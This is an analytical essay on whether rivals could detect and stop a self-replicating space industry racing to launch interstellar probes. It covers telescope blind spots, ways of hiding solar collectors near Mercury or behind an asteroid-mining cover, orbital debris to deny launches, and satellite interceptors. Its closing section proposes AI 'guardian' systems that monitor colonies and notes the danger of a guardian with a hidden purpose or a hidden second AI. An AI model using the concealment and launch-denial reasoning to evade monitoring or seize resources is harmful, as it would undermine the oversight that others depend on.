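| Waste heat from a large swarm | Any infrared telescope that can point near the Sun | The whole solar system | Any very large industry |
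| Launcher tests | Infrared telescopes | The whole solar system | Moving cargo between planets |
| Probes in flight | Infrared telescopes | About 10 million kilometres | A scientific flyby |

### Rockets and the blind spot beyond high orbit

Nobody can hide a rocket launch, but the launches for a small lunar seed would hardly stand out among the 10,000 Starship flights a year that Musk wants. A 100-tonne seed would need between four and fifteen flights, depending on the refuelling, while a 250,000-tonne seed would take a full year of flights at that rate. A group that chose the smaller seed to avoid attention would need about eleven more doublings to reach the same mass.

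Spacecraft are much harder to follow once they leave the orbits that most satellites use. McDowell (2018), an astronomer who tracks artificial objects, judged that knowledge of them was good below 50,000 kilometres and very poor above 150,000, which is less than halfway to the Moon. The American catalogue listed some of the objects that had escaped from Earth, but not their orbits. McDowell (2019), in *Further Out*, wrote that no organisation was responsible for tracking anything in deep space. Astronomers looking for asteroids found such objects by accident. According to Flying's *Elon Musk’s Tesla Spotlights Call for Transparency*, they once mistook the car that SpaceX had sent into orbit around the Sun for an asteroid, though professionals and amateurs soon corrected the mistake.

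Ground telescopes struggle even near the Moon, because objects there are faint and often badly lit (*Unified Orbit-Attitude Estimation and Sensor Tasking Framework*, 2026). No monitoring system covers the region beyond the reach of ground radars (Dong and Akan, *CisLunarSense*, 2026). The US Space Force has started to fill this gap by designing its first satellite network for the space between Earth and the Moon, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Begins Charting Military Presence in Cislunar Space* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *US Space Force Declares Far Side of the Moon a "Warfighting Domain"*, puts the number of satellites at five or more. A prototype should fly in mid-2027 (Aviation Week, *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27*, 2026). These satellites might spot a factory on the Moon, but they wouldn't be much help in spotting one at Mercury or in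 the asteroid belt.

### What asteroid telescopes could pick up

Farther out, rivals would depend mainly on telescopes built to find asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in June 2026. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which Rubin finds 91 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and 72 percent of those more than 140 metres across. One square kilometre of collectors that scattered light like dark rock would be about as easy to see as an asteroid 1.1 kilometres across.

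Astronomers might still take a while to pick out the collectors. In the simulation, Rubin discovers more than five million asteroids and other small bodies, and the software needs two sightings a night on three nights within two weeks to work out an orbit. Collectors that used engines or the pressure of sunlight to change course might not fit any orbit the software expects. New objects should become easier to notice after Rubin's first two years, when it will have made about 70 percent of its discoveries.

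NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will look for heat instead of reflected light. Engineers were still preparing it in October 2026, according to NASA (2026), and Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*, give September 2027 as its launch date. It suits this job because collectors have to get rid of the sunlight they don't turn into power. If a collector uses a third of the sunlight *S* that falls on each square metre and radiates the rest from both faces, its temperature *T* satisfies

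2*σT*⁴ = ⅔*S*.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, *S* is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so *T* is about 480 K (210 °C). A surface that hot glows most strongly at a wavelength of 6 micrometres, and one of NEO Surveyor's two cameras covers 6 to 10 micrometres. Mainzer and colleagues say this camera must detect sources as faint as 110 to 280 microjanskys (a unit of brightness), depending on where it points. The next table uses the 280-microjansky limit and assumes that the collectors face the telescope. In the first two rows, the telescope is as far from the collectors as Earth is from the Sun, and in the third it is twice that far.

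| Where the collectors are | Temperature | Signal from 1 km² | Smallest area above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Mercury's distance | 480 K | 84,000 microjanskys | 3,300 m², if the telescope could look there |
| At Earth's distance | 300 K | 8,700 microjanskys | 32,000 m² |
| In the asteroid belt | 180 K | About 50 microjanskys | About 6 km² |

A first square kilometre of collectors floating in open space at Earth's distance from the Sun would be brighter than the limit, by about three times even if its mirrors absorbed only a tenth of the light. On the surface of an asteroid or Mercury, the same collectors would be very hard to see from afar, because they would cover less than a two-thousandth of the visible face of a 55-kilometre asteroid and a far smaller fraction of Mercury's.

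Refining equipment would be easier to detect because it runs hotter. NEO Surveyor's other camera could just detect a factory in the asteroid belt that shed 65 megawatts through radiators at 1,000 K. Such a factory would contain about 8,000 tonnes of machinery if it used as much power per tonne as Metzger and colleagues' lunar equipment. Next to a 55-kilometre asteroid, which is already much brighter than the detection limit, the factory would have to be roughly five times as large to raise their combined brightness by a tenth. Its owners could also make it harder to see at these wavelengths by using cooler radiators, but these would need much more area.

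### Hidden by the Sun

Mercury is the best place to hide from these telescopes. As seen from Earth, it never gets more than 28° from the Sun, and NEO Surveyor's survey won't cover the sky within 45° of the Sun. The survey will therefore miss anything that stays within about 0.7 of Earth's distance from the Sun, however hot it is.

Ground telescopes can look a little closer to the Sun during twilight, which *Tuning the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) Observing Strategy* (2023) describes as Rubin's only chance to see objects inside Earth's orbit. *The discovery and characterization of a kilometre sized asteroid* (2022) reports that a twilight search found an asteroid inside the orbit of Venus, and *A Deep and Wide Twilight Survey for Asteroids* (2022) describes another search that could detect asteroids a few hundred metres across near that orbit. But the twilight search in *Preliminary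 estimates of the Zwicky Transient Facility 'Ayló'chaxnim asteroid population completeness* (2020) covered nothing closer than 35° to the Sun, which excludes Mercury.

Cameras built to study the Sun can see this region, but they are less sensitive. Steffl, Cunningham and colleagues (2013), in *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager*, looked for asteroids inside Mercury's orbit in images from one of NASA's two STEREO spacecraft. Four people watched films made from the images and found none. The team concluded that no dark asteroid there is more than 5.7 kilometres across. Collectors as dark as an asteroid of that size would need an area of about 25 square kilometres to look as bright, or almost 100 square kilometres at Mercury's distance, where the sunlight is weaker.

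Even this assumes that the collectors stay close together and away from Mercury's glare. Each pixel in the processed images covers about 50,000 kilometres at Earth's distance from the Sun, so a group spread over several pixels would be harder to find. The search also appeared in 2013, about four years after its images were taken in the winter of 2008–09. If industry doubled every month, a swarm would grow from its first square kilometre to launch scale in less time than that.

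A finished launch-scale swarm would be easy to detect. It would absorb about 3 × 10²⁰ watts, some 1,800 times the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth, and eventually radiate nearly all of it as heat. Its collectors would have about 260 times the area of Earth's disc. The swarm would also far outshine nearby Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, and so receives almost exactly as much sunlight.

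The first launch could come before the swarm got that big, because a single 35-tonne fission probe needs only about a fiftieth of that swarm's power. The table shows how much warning would remain before there was enough power for that launch, starting from different sizes of swarm near Mercury.

| Collector area | What could reveal it | Doublings left | At one a month | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
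| 1 km² | A camera orbiting Mercury | 29 | 2.4 years | 29 years |
| 100 km² | A camera like STEREO's, if the collectors stay together | 23 | 1.9 years | 23 years |
| 190,000 km² | A 1 percent rise in heat from Mercury and its surroundings | 12 | 1 year | 12 years |
| 19 million km² | As much heat as Mercury itself gives off | 5 | 5 months | 5 years |

Detecting the swarm in the third row would take a deliberate effort, because astronomers would have to predict very accurately how Mercury's brightness changes as it orbits. By the fourth row, almost anyone observing Mercury in infrared light would notice the swarm.

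The cheapest way to get more warning is to send cameras to Mercury. BepiColombo was due to enter orbit there in November 2026 with cameras that can pick out features tens of metres across. A few small spacecraft like it could provide most of the 29 doublings of warning in the first row, as long as they kept working and nobody disabled them.

### Testing and firing the launcher

A coilgun launching the fission probe would waste about 10¹⁸ watts as heat for seven minutes, roughly six times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A test with a one-kilogram dummy would waste about 3 × 10¹³ watts, more than humanity's energy use. But the track is 35 million kilometres long, so if it released the heat from a small test slowly over a month, no single stretch would be bright enough for NEO Surveyor to detect.

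Lasers and microwave beams would be easier to notice. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (2016) argues that the radiation escaping from such beams could far exceed everything humanity has leaked into space. Guillochon and Loeb (2015), in *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, calculated that a microwave beam pushing cargo between two planets would produce radio flashes that astronomers could detect from about 300 light-years away.

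*Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) repeats the calculation for a laser. Its example uses 1.5 terawatts, about a tenth of the power humanity consumes, to accelerate one tonne at 1 g to 400 kilometres a second. The laser is an array 10 to 40 kilometres across, made of tiles. Small misalignments of the tiles make about 5 percent of the light miss the sail. An observer in the path of that light would see what looks like a flash from a star, lasting about thirty seconds. NASA's new Roman telescope could detect the flash from anywhere in the galaxy.

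The observer would have to be in the right place, though. At 26,000 light-years, the leak from one launch could be detected over only about a trillionth of the sky. A rival in our own solar system would probably be outside the beam too, but could detect the laser's waste heat. If the laser is 50 percent efficient, it gives off another 1.5 terawatts as heat in every direction. Radiated at 300 K and seen from as far away as Earth is from the Sun, that heat would be about 50,000 times NEO Surveyor's detection limit. The interstellar laser considered earlier, which uses 1 percent of a launch-scale swarm's output, would be hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as this one.

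The probes themselves would be very hard to track. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated how a fast spacecraft would reflect the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. As the spacecraft went by, the reflected signal would quickly cool and brighten while its source moved across the sky. They knew of no natural object that would produce this pattern. It is clear at 0.95*c* and 0.99*c* but much weaker at 0.64*c*, and they had not worked out how far away current instruments could detect it.

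For the probes considered here, the detection range is probably tiny. At 0.8*c*, each square metre of a probe's front would reflect less than a thousandth of a watt of this radiation, while interstellar gas would heat it with about 24,000 watts, so the heat would be much easier to detect. Even so, a telescope as sensitive as NEO Surveyor would have to be within about 10 million kilometres of a probe with a front of one square metre. The probe would cross that distance in less than a minute, and each NEO Surveyor observation takes three minutes. Rivals who wanted to count launches would therefore do better to watch the launcher.

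### Could a project stay secret?

Jordan Stone suggests that the first group to start a swarm could pass as an asteroid-mining company for years. Its collectors could stay near the asteroid, where the owners could plausibly say they were only powering the mine. The collectors could also be too thin for telescopes on Earth to see edge-on, or could orbit on the far side of the Sun. Stone sees only about a 20 percent chance that someone could get away with something like this, and even then not for long.

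Turning collectors edge-on to Earth to hide them would reduce their power, because they need to face the Sun. If the directions to the Sun and Earth are an angle *φ* apart as seen from the collector, a collector that is edge-on to Earth can receive at most sin *φ* of full sunlight. In the middle of the asteroid belt, *φ* never exceeds about 22°, so a collector hidden this way would lose at least 63 percent of its power. Closer to the Sun, *φ* is sometimes near 90° and a hidden collector would lose almost no power, but *φ* changes as the collector orbits. This method also works only against observers in one direction.

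The far side of the Sun has the same weakness. The two STEREO spacecraft drifted away from Earth in opposite directions by about 22.5° a year, a rate that takes a spacecraft to the far side in eight years. A government that wanted permanent coverage could station a few telescopes around the Sun.

The mining cover story is more convincing because it would be mostly true. A company that sold metal and rocket fuel would need the same excavators, furnaces and collectors, and it could build a large industry before doing anything that only made sense for a swarm.

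A commenter replied to Stone that most of the technology doesn't exist yet and that the people working on its parts are scattered and short of money. Closing the gap quickly would take a joint research programme larger than Apollo, which could hardly be kept secret. This is a strong objection to a secret project that starts from today's industry, but a weaker one after full automation, when AI could do the research in data centres that look like any others and many companies might already have factories in space. But rivals would have capable AI too, and could use it to analyse every telescope image and shipping record they could get. Starting in secret seems possible under those conditions, but staying secret through the last ten doublings does not, unless those doublings take only months.

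### Knowing what it is for

Detecting a swarm is much easier than knowing what its owners intend. Even 10²⁰ watts could plausibly be for peaceful use, since an AI company might want all of it for computing. Rivals could watch the swarm grow from the first square kilometre and still have no evidence that anyone planned to leave the solar system.

A launcher is better evidence, but a small one could have other uses. Guillochon and Loeb describe a laser for trips between Earth and Mars, and compare a 10-gigawatt version, which could push seven kilograms, to the data centres companies are already building. Power beams could also raise satellites to higher orbits.

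The speed a launcher is built for is probably the best clue to its purpose. At 0.01*c*, cargo would reach Neptune in about 17 days, so there is little reason to go much faster within the solar system. A launcher built for 0.5*c* would have two obvious uses, sending probes to other stars and striking a target. A 35-tonne probe at that speed has as much kinetic energy as more than 100,000 one-megaton bombs, so rivals might fear an attack before they considered an interstellar mission.

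Observers who saw a probe launched toward another star couldn't tell by telescope whether it carried a camera or a replicator. A large braking system would suggest that the probe was meant to stop, but rivals would have to inspect it before it left, or else rely on documents or someone inside the project. Full automation might make such insiders rare, since a project that would once have needed thousands of engineers might need only a few owners who knew its purpose.

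Rivals might therefore recognise an interstellar project only when launcher testing began. In the fast case, where industry in space doubles every month, they would then have about a year before the first launch. The first square kilometre of collectors would have been built about three and a half years before that launch.

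## What rivals could do in time

A year's warning would give a rival time to threaten the launcher's owner, or perhaps attack the launcher, but far too little time to build a second swarm. Even if the rival landed a 250,000-tonne seed on the day it recognised the project, and its industry doubled every month, it would need two and a half years to collect enough power for one fission probe. It would have to start much earlier, when the leader's collectors might still be powering only a mine.

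### The price of catching up

Jordan Stone expects the area of the leader's collectors to grow about 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five, once the first collectors are powering the production of more. A follower that starts four years later with the same technology stays four years behind unless it begins with 80 times the leader's initial area. Stone estimates that if the leader spent $500 million on its first collectors, the follower would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

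Those figures imply a doubling time of about seven and a half months over the first four years. A delay of *d* years multiplies the starting cost by 2^(*d*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in years. The table shows what a follower would have to spend to match a leader who started with $500 million.

| Delay | Doubling every month | Every six months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $4 billion | $700 million | $600 million |
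| 1 year | $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 4 years | More money than exists | $128 billion | $8 billion |

Many governments could find $40 billion, but Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch so much hardware in time. At about $1,500 per kilogram, the money would pay to launch roughly 27,000 tonnes into orbit if the hardware were free. SpaceX would need more than ten years to launch that much at its average rate since 2023, but ten days at the 10,000 Starship flights a year that Musk wants.

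Most rivals have no launch company comparable to SpaceX. It carries out more than five of every six American launches, according to *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market”* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) summarises, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why Starship could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. If two sides sent seeds in that proportion, the smaller would be between six and seven doublings behind. It could make this up in under seven months if industry doubled every month, but would need more than six years if it doubled every year.

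A commenter on Stone's post objected that long delays wouldn't happen, because anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth and would already be racing to do so. The commenter compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

This objection also weakens the $40 billion figure. If the follower's industry on Earth doubles every year, it is 16 times as large after four years, so raising $40 billion is no harder than raising $2.5 billion was at the start. Catching up gets harder only to the extent that the leader's swarm grows faster than the follower's economy.

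Stone replied that a weaker actor might move into space while everyone else was still building on Earth. It might already own mines and factories in space, or spend a share of its income that others would consider reckless, or its rivals might be too busy fighting for survival. These seem like reasons for a gap of months rather than years, because after a few doublings on Earth, a seed would take such a small part of a large economy's output that nobody would have to choose between launching one and building on Earth. But if industry doubles every month, a three-month gap is still an eightfold lead.

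The chance to catch up can also disappear quickly. A rival that noticed 100 square kilometres of collectors could match them with about 800 tonnes of film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, or eight Starship loads. If it didn't notice until there were 190,000 square kilometres, it would need 1.5 million tonnes. Launching that much would take a year and a half at Musk's rate, and the leader's swarm might double eighteen times in the meantime. These masses don't include struts, engines or the fuel to get near the Sun.

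### Blocking the way to space

Rivals could instead try to keep the leader from getting its machines into space, for example by filling low orbits with debris. A leader already in space could do the same to them. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, calculates how much debris this would take. If a rocket hits *E* pieces of debris on average, and any hit would destroy it, its chance of getting through is e^(−*E*). A rocket spends only about eight minutes passing through the debris, so today's debris would destroy about one in two million. At *E* = 10, only one rocket in 22,000 would survive.

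Moorhouse estimates that 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains could do this, or about 40 Starship loads. The note makes a mistake in converting kilograms to tonnes, and its formula actually gives nearly 60,000 tonnes, or about 400 loads. Both figures assume that the grains are the worst possible size and that every hit is fatal, and Moorhouse expects the real amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger. Shields would help too. The International Space Station has thin outer sheets that break up small grains before they reach the wall behind them. If a rocket's shield stopped nine hits out of ten, *E* would fall from 10 to 1, and 37 percent of launches would succeed.

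An actor might send self-sufficient machines into space and then use debris to shut everyone else out. But hundreds of gravel launches would be hard to disguise, and other countries could bomb the launch sites. Launching rock from the Moon would avoid that problem, but the rock would have to pass through the upper atmosphere 10 to 20 times before it settled into a low orbit. This would give everyone else three to six months to react, and loose sand would mostly miss the right orbit. Moorhouse also points out that an actor strong enough to win the resulting fight on Earth wouldn't need the debris. In the forum discussion of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse considers the idea much less important than it seemed before the research, but thinks there could be much better ways to block launches.

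Rivals could hit rockets while their engines are still firing. The United States plans to do this to ballistic missiles with Golden Dome, a missile defence programme whose satellites would ram them. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many satellites the programme would need against different adversaries. It would need many because satellites keep moving, so most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off.

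A rough calculation shows that rockets going to orbit are easier targets than missiles, because they fire their engines for eight or nine minutes rather than three to five. Suppose an interceptor averages 5 kilometres a second. If it has 150 seconds to reach a missile, it can cover 750 kilometres in any direction, so keeping one interceptor within reach takes about 340 satellites. If it has 400 seconds to reach a rocket going to orbit, about 50 satellites are enough. If a rival launched ten of these rockets at once, stopping them all would take about 500.

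The podcast that Forethought summarises also covers how rivals could fight back, by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. A strike on a launch site needs only hours or days of preparation, but it could start a war and would not affect machines that have already left. A lunar industry that imports 1 percent of its mass stalls when launches from Earth stop, while one that makes everything itself keeps doubling. If the seed can make everything itself from the start, a blockade is too late once it lands, which in the fast case is three and a half years before the first probe launch.

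Stone suggests another kind of obstruction, in which one actor puts its collectors closer to the Sun and shades everyone else's. Others would respond by moving closer still, until the collectors got too hot. Shading wouldn't matter before the first launches, because a launch-scale swarm covers less than a millionth of the sphere around the Sun. If the rival's collectors orbited in every direction, its swarm would have to double about 19 more times to halve everyone else's sunlight.

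### Attacking the launcher

Stone compares two actors who both want the galaxy. The first uses lasers on Earth or in orbit to push a probe to Alpha Centauri, where it will build a swarm. The second builds a swarm around the Sun before sending anything. Stone expects the second to win because it would soon be powerful enough to interfere with the first actor's laser. Interfering while the probe was speeding up would make it travel more slowly. If the probe also needed the laser to brake, the second actor could block the beam years later, and the probe would shoot past the star. The first actor could avoid this by using rocket engines, but would then find it hard to make the trip in much less than 100 years.

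How well interference works depends on how long the probe needs the beam. A 100-gigawatt laser, the size planned for Breakthrough Starshot, would have to push a one-tonne probe for nearly a year and a half to bring it to 0.1*c*, which gives a rival plenty of time to interfere. A launch-scale swarm can launch a much heavier probe in minutes or hours. Probes that brake with a rocket or a magnetic sail don't need a beam at the destination. Interference is therefore a good weapon against an actor with little power, but not against one that already has a swarm.

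Heavy probes leave little room for Stone's choice. The fission probe needs about a fiftieth of a launch-scale swarm, so its owner has to build at home before launching. A rival would then do better to attack the launcher. Nobody could guard every part of a coilgun 35 million kilometres long, and one break could stop a launch. But a spacecraft from Earth takes months to reach Mercury's distance from the Sun, so the rival would need several months' warning or weapons already nearby. An owner who used thousands of separate lasers would be much harder to stop.

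### Threats before launch

Rivals could also threaten what the launcher's owners have on Earth. They could do this within days, but it would have to be before the launch. Punishing the owners afterwards wouldn't bring the probe back, so the owners might not believe that anyone would carry out the threat.

Nuclear weapons make such threats serious today. But a satellite that could ram a rocket on its way to orbit might also be able to ram a nuclear missile, so an actor that built enough interceptors to keep its rivals out of space would weaken their ability to retaliate. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it.

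An industrial lead might also weaken deterrence. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* introduces a conversation in which Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure is presumably 30 years because countries have recently doubled their output about that often. This comparison seems too simple for nuclear weapons, since a country with 30-year-old missiles can still destroy cities unless a rival can shoot the missiles down.

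The bigger problem is that launcher tests come late. In the fast case, they begin when the swarm already delivers 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, 200 times what industry on Earth could use at its heat limit. The swarm would have passed that limit seven or eight months earlier. Rivals who waited for proof of an interstellar project would therefore be threatening an actor far more powerful than all of them together. They would have a better chance if they based their threats on the size of the swarm, but they would then risk a war over what might only be a power station.

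### Has someone already won?

If power matters this much, someone may win the contest long before the first launch. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant simply by growing, without attacking anyone. The argument assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In Davidson's simplified model, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ reaches

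*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after a time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output, the rest of the world has 40 percent, and they don't trade or share technology. By the time the larger economy has grown 500-fold, roughly what Earth's heat limit allows, the smaller one has only tripled. The leader's share has risen from 60 percent to more than 99 percent.

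The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the others could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States now has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

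The strongest objection is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by helping foreign manufacturers build robots in their own countries. If they helped German manufacturers, for example, the new factories would be German. Davidson later added that a company such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could refuse a bad deal and wait a few months to work with the follower instead. If followers copied everything and grew as fast as the leader, a leader with a 60 percent share would stay at 60 percent. Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

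A single company would find it harder to overtake everyone else. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need almost nine doublings. That would take about nine months if its capital doubled every month, or about nine years if it doubled every year, and the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for most of that time.

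The leader could also pull ahead by taking unclaimed resources in the solar system. Davidson, like MacAskill in *How to make the future better*, thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent. He doesn't try to settle whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the solar system. Even if it couldn't, its share might be permanent, while a lead in technology disappears once others catch up.

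Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it were years ahead in AI, or perhaps only months. But this assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong trade embargo, and frightened rivals might do either.

Stone guesses that humanity's long-term future is about 70 percent determined by the contest on Earth and 30 percent by the contest for the solar system, with only "a rounding error" left for the race to other stars. That last estimate looks overconfident. If a rounding error means 1 percent, then someone would have to win control of the solar system in about 29 of every 30 cases in which nobody has won on Earth. Stone's arguments about head starts and hidden mining make such a victory plausible, but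 not nearly certain. Stone also thinks that open competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, so even a small chance of it could matter a great deal.

Interstellar launch matters on its own only if nobody controls Earth or the solar system when the first probe is ready. That could happen if rivals copied each other's technology and grew at similar rates, or if each could still do the others serious harm. Launching would also have to take few enough resources for more than one actor to do it, as is the case for a 35-tonne fission probe but not for a 500-tonne replicator at 0.5*c*. Early arrivals would also have to keep what they reached, which depends on how much faster later probes could fly and how soon a settlement could defend itself.

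An actor that expected to lose everything in the solar system would also have strong reason to launch a probe while it still could. The winner might send faster probes after it, so this would work best if later probes could not be made much faster.

### A guardian on every probe

Rivals' remaining option is to agree on rules before anyone can launch. Few rules exist now. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but American law lets companies keep what they mine there, and Stone thinks building a Dyson swarm is legal. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that early work on rules could make an irreversible mistake less likely, but says it is much less clear how to make a difference here than on the problems 80,000 Hours recommends most highly.

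Forethought's plan to put an AI guardian on every departing probe expands on one sentence in AI 2040's supplement on space. The guardian's name, "nightwatchman", comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Besides protecting property, Forethought's guardian would prevent the colony from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe.

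To do this, the guardian would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It might have to watch every large factory, check how people used their computers, and make sure no new superintelligence could interfere with it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the guardian. People in distant systems could also ask it to enforce contracts between them.

Forethought sees a risk of locking in bad rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but people could find ways around one that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Some terms are also hard to define. AI 2040 would ban slavery and torture everywhere, but its supplement acknowledges that advanced AI might have to think at length to work out exactly what the ban covers. Forethought suggests delaying the first probes to allow time for such questions,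 and that the guardians could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other.

A shared fault is another danger. If every guardian uses the same design, and that design has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them fail. With ten independent designs, each with the same 1 percent chance of a fault, it is practically impossible for all of them to be faulty, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 10 percent. Ten designs are therefore better if a failure ruins only the systems that use the faulty one, but worse if a single rogue system could destroy everything, which is one of the things the guardians are supposed to prevent.

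Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software could eventually make the guardians reliable enough. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. That condition is sensible, because a guardian with a hidden purpose would be at least as dangerous as the colonists it was watching.

Rivals would also need to know that every departing probe carried the guardian. Comparing two copies of a program is easy, but it doesn't rule out a second AI hidden in the hardware. Spot checks wouldn't be enough either, because even one unguarded probe could copy itself. A launch-scale swarm could send 3.2 million light probes a year, and inspectors would have to check 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of catching a single unguarded one. It would be more practical to share control of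 the launcher, so that it couldn't fire without everyone's approval, and to watch for anyone building another.

Such an agreement would probably take years to negotiate, and an actor who expected to win would have little reason to sign. The podcast on launch dominance covers how a lead in space could shape a wider bargain between the United States and China even without a space race. Each side would have the most to offer while still unsure of winning. Those who expected a small share would also have to accept the terms. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* rejects the plan's permanent property rights, but still ranks the future it describes above at least 95 percent of the outcomes its author expects.

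Rivals might still be able to correct some violations. If an unguarded probe left at 0.5*c* for a star 30 light-years away and a guarded one followed five years later at 0.8*c*, the guarded probe would have more than 17 years to build up its strength before the other arrived.
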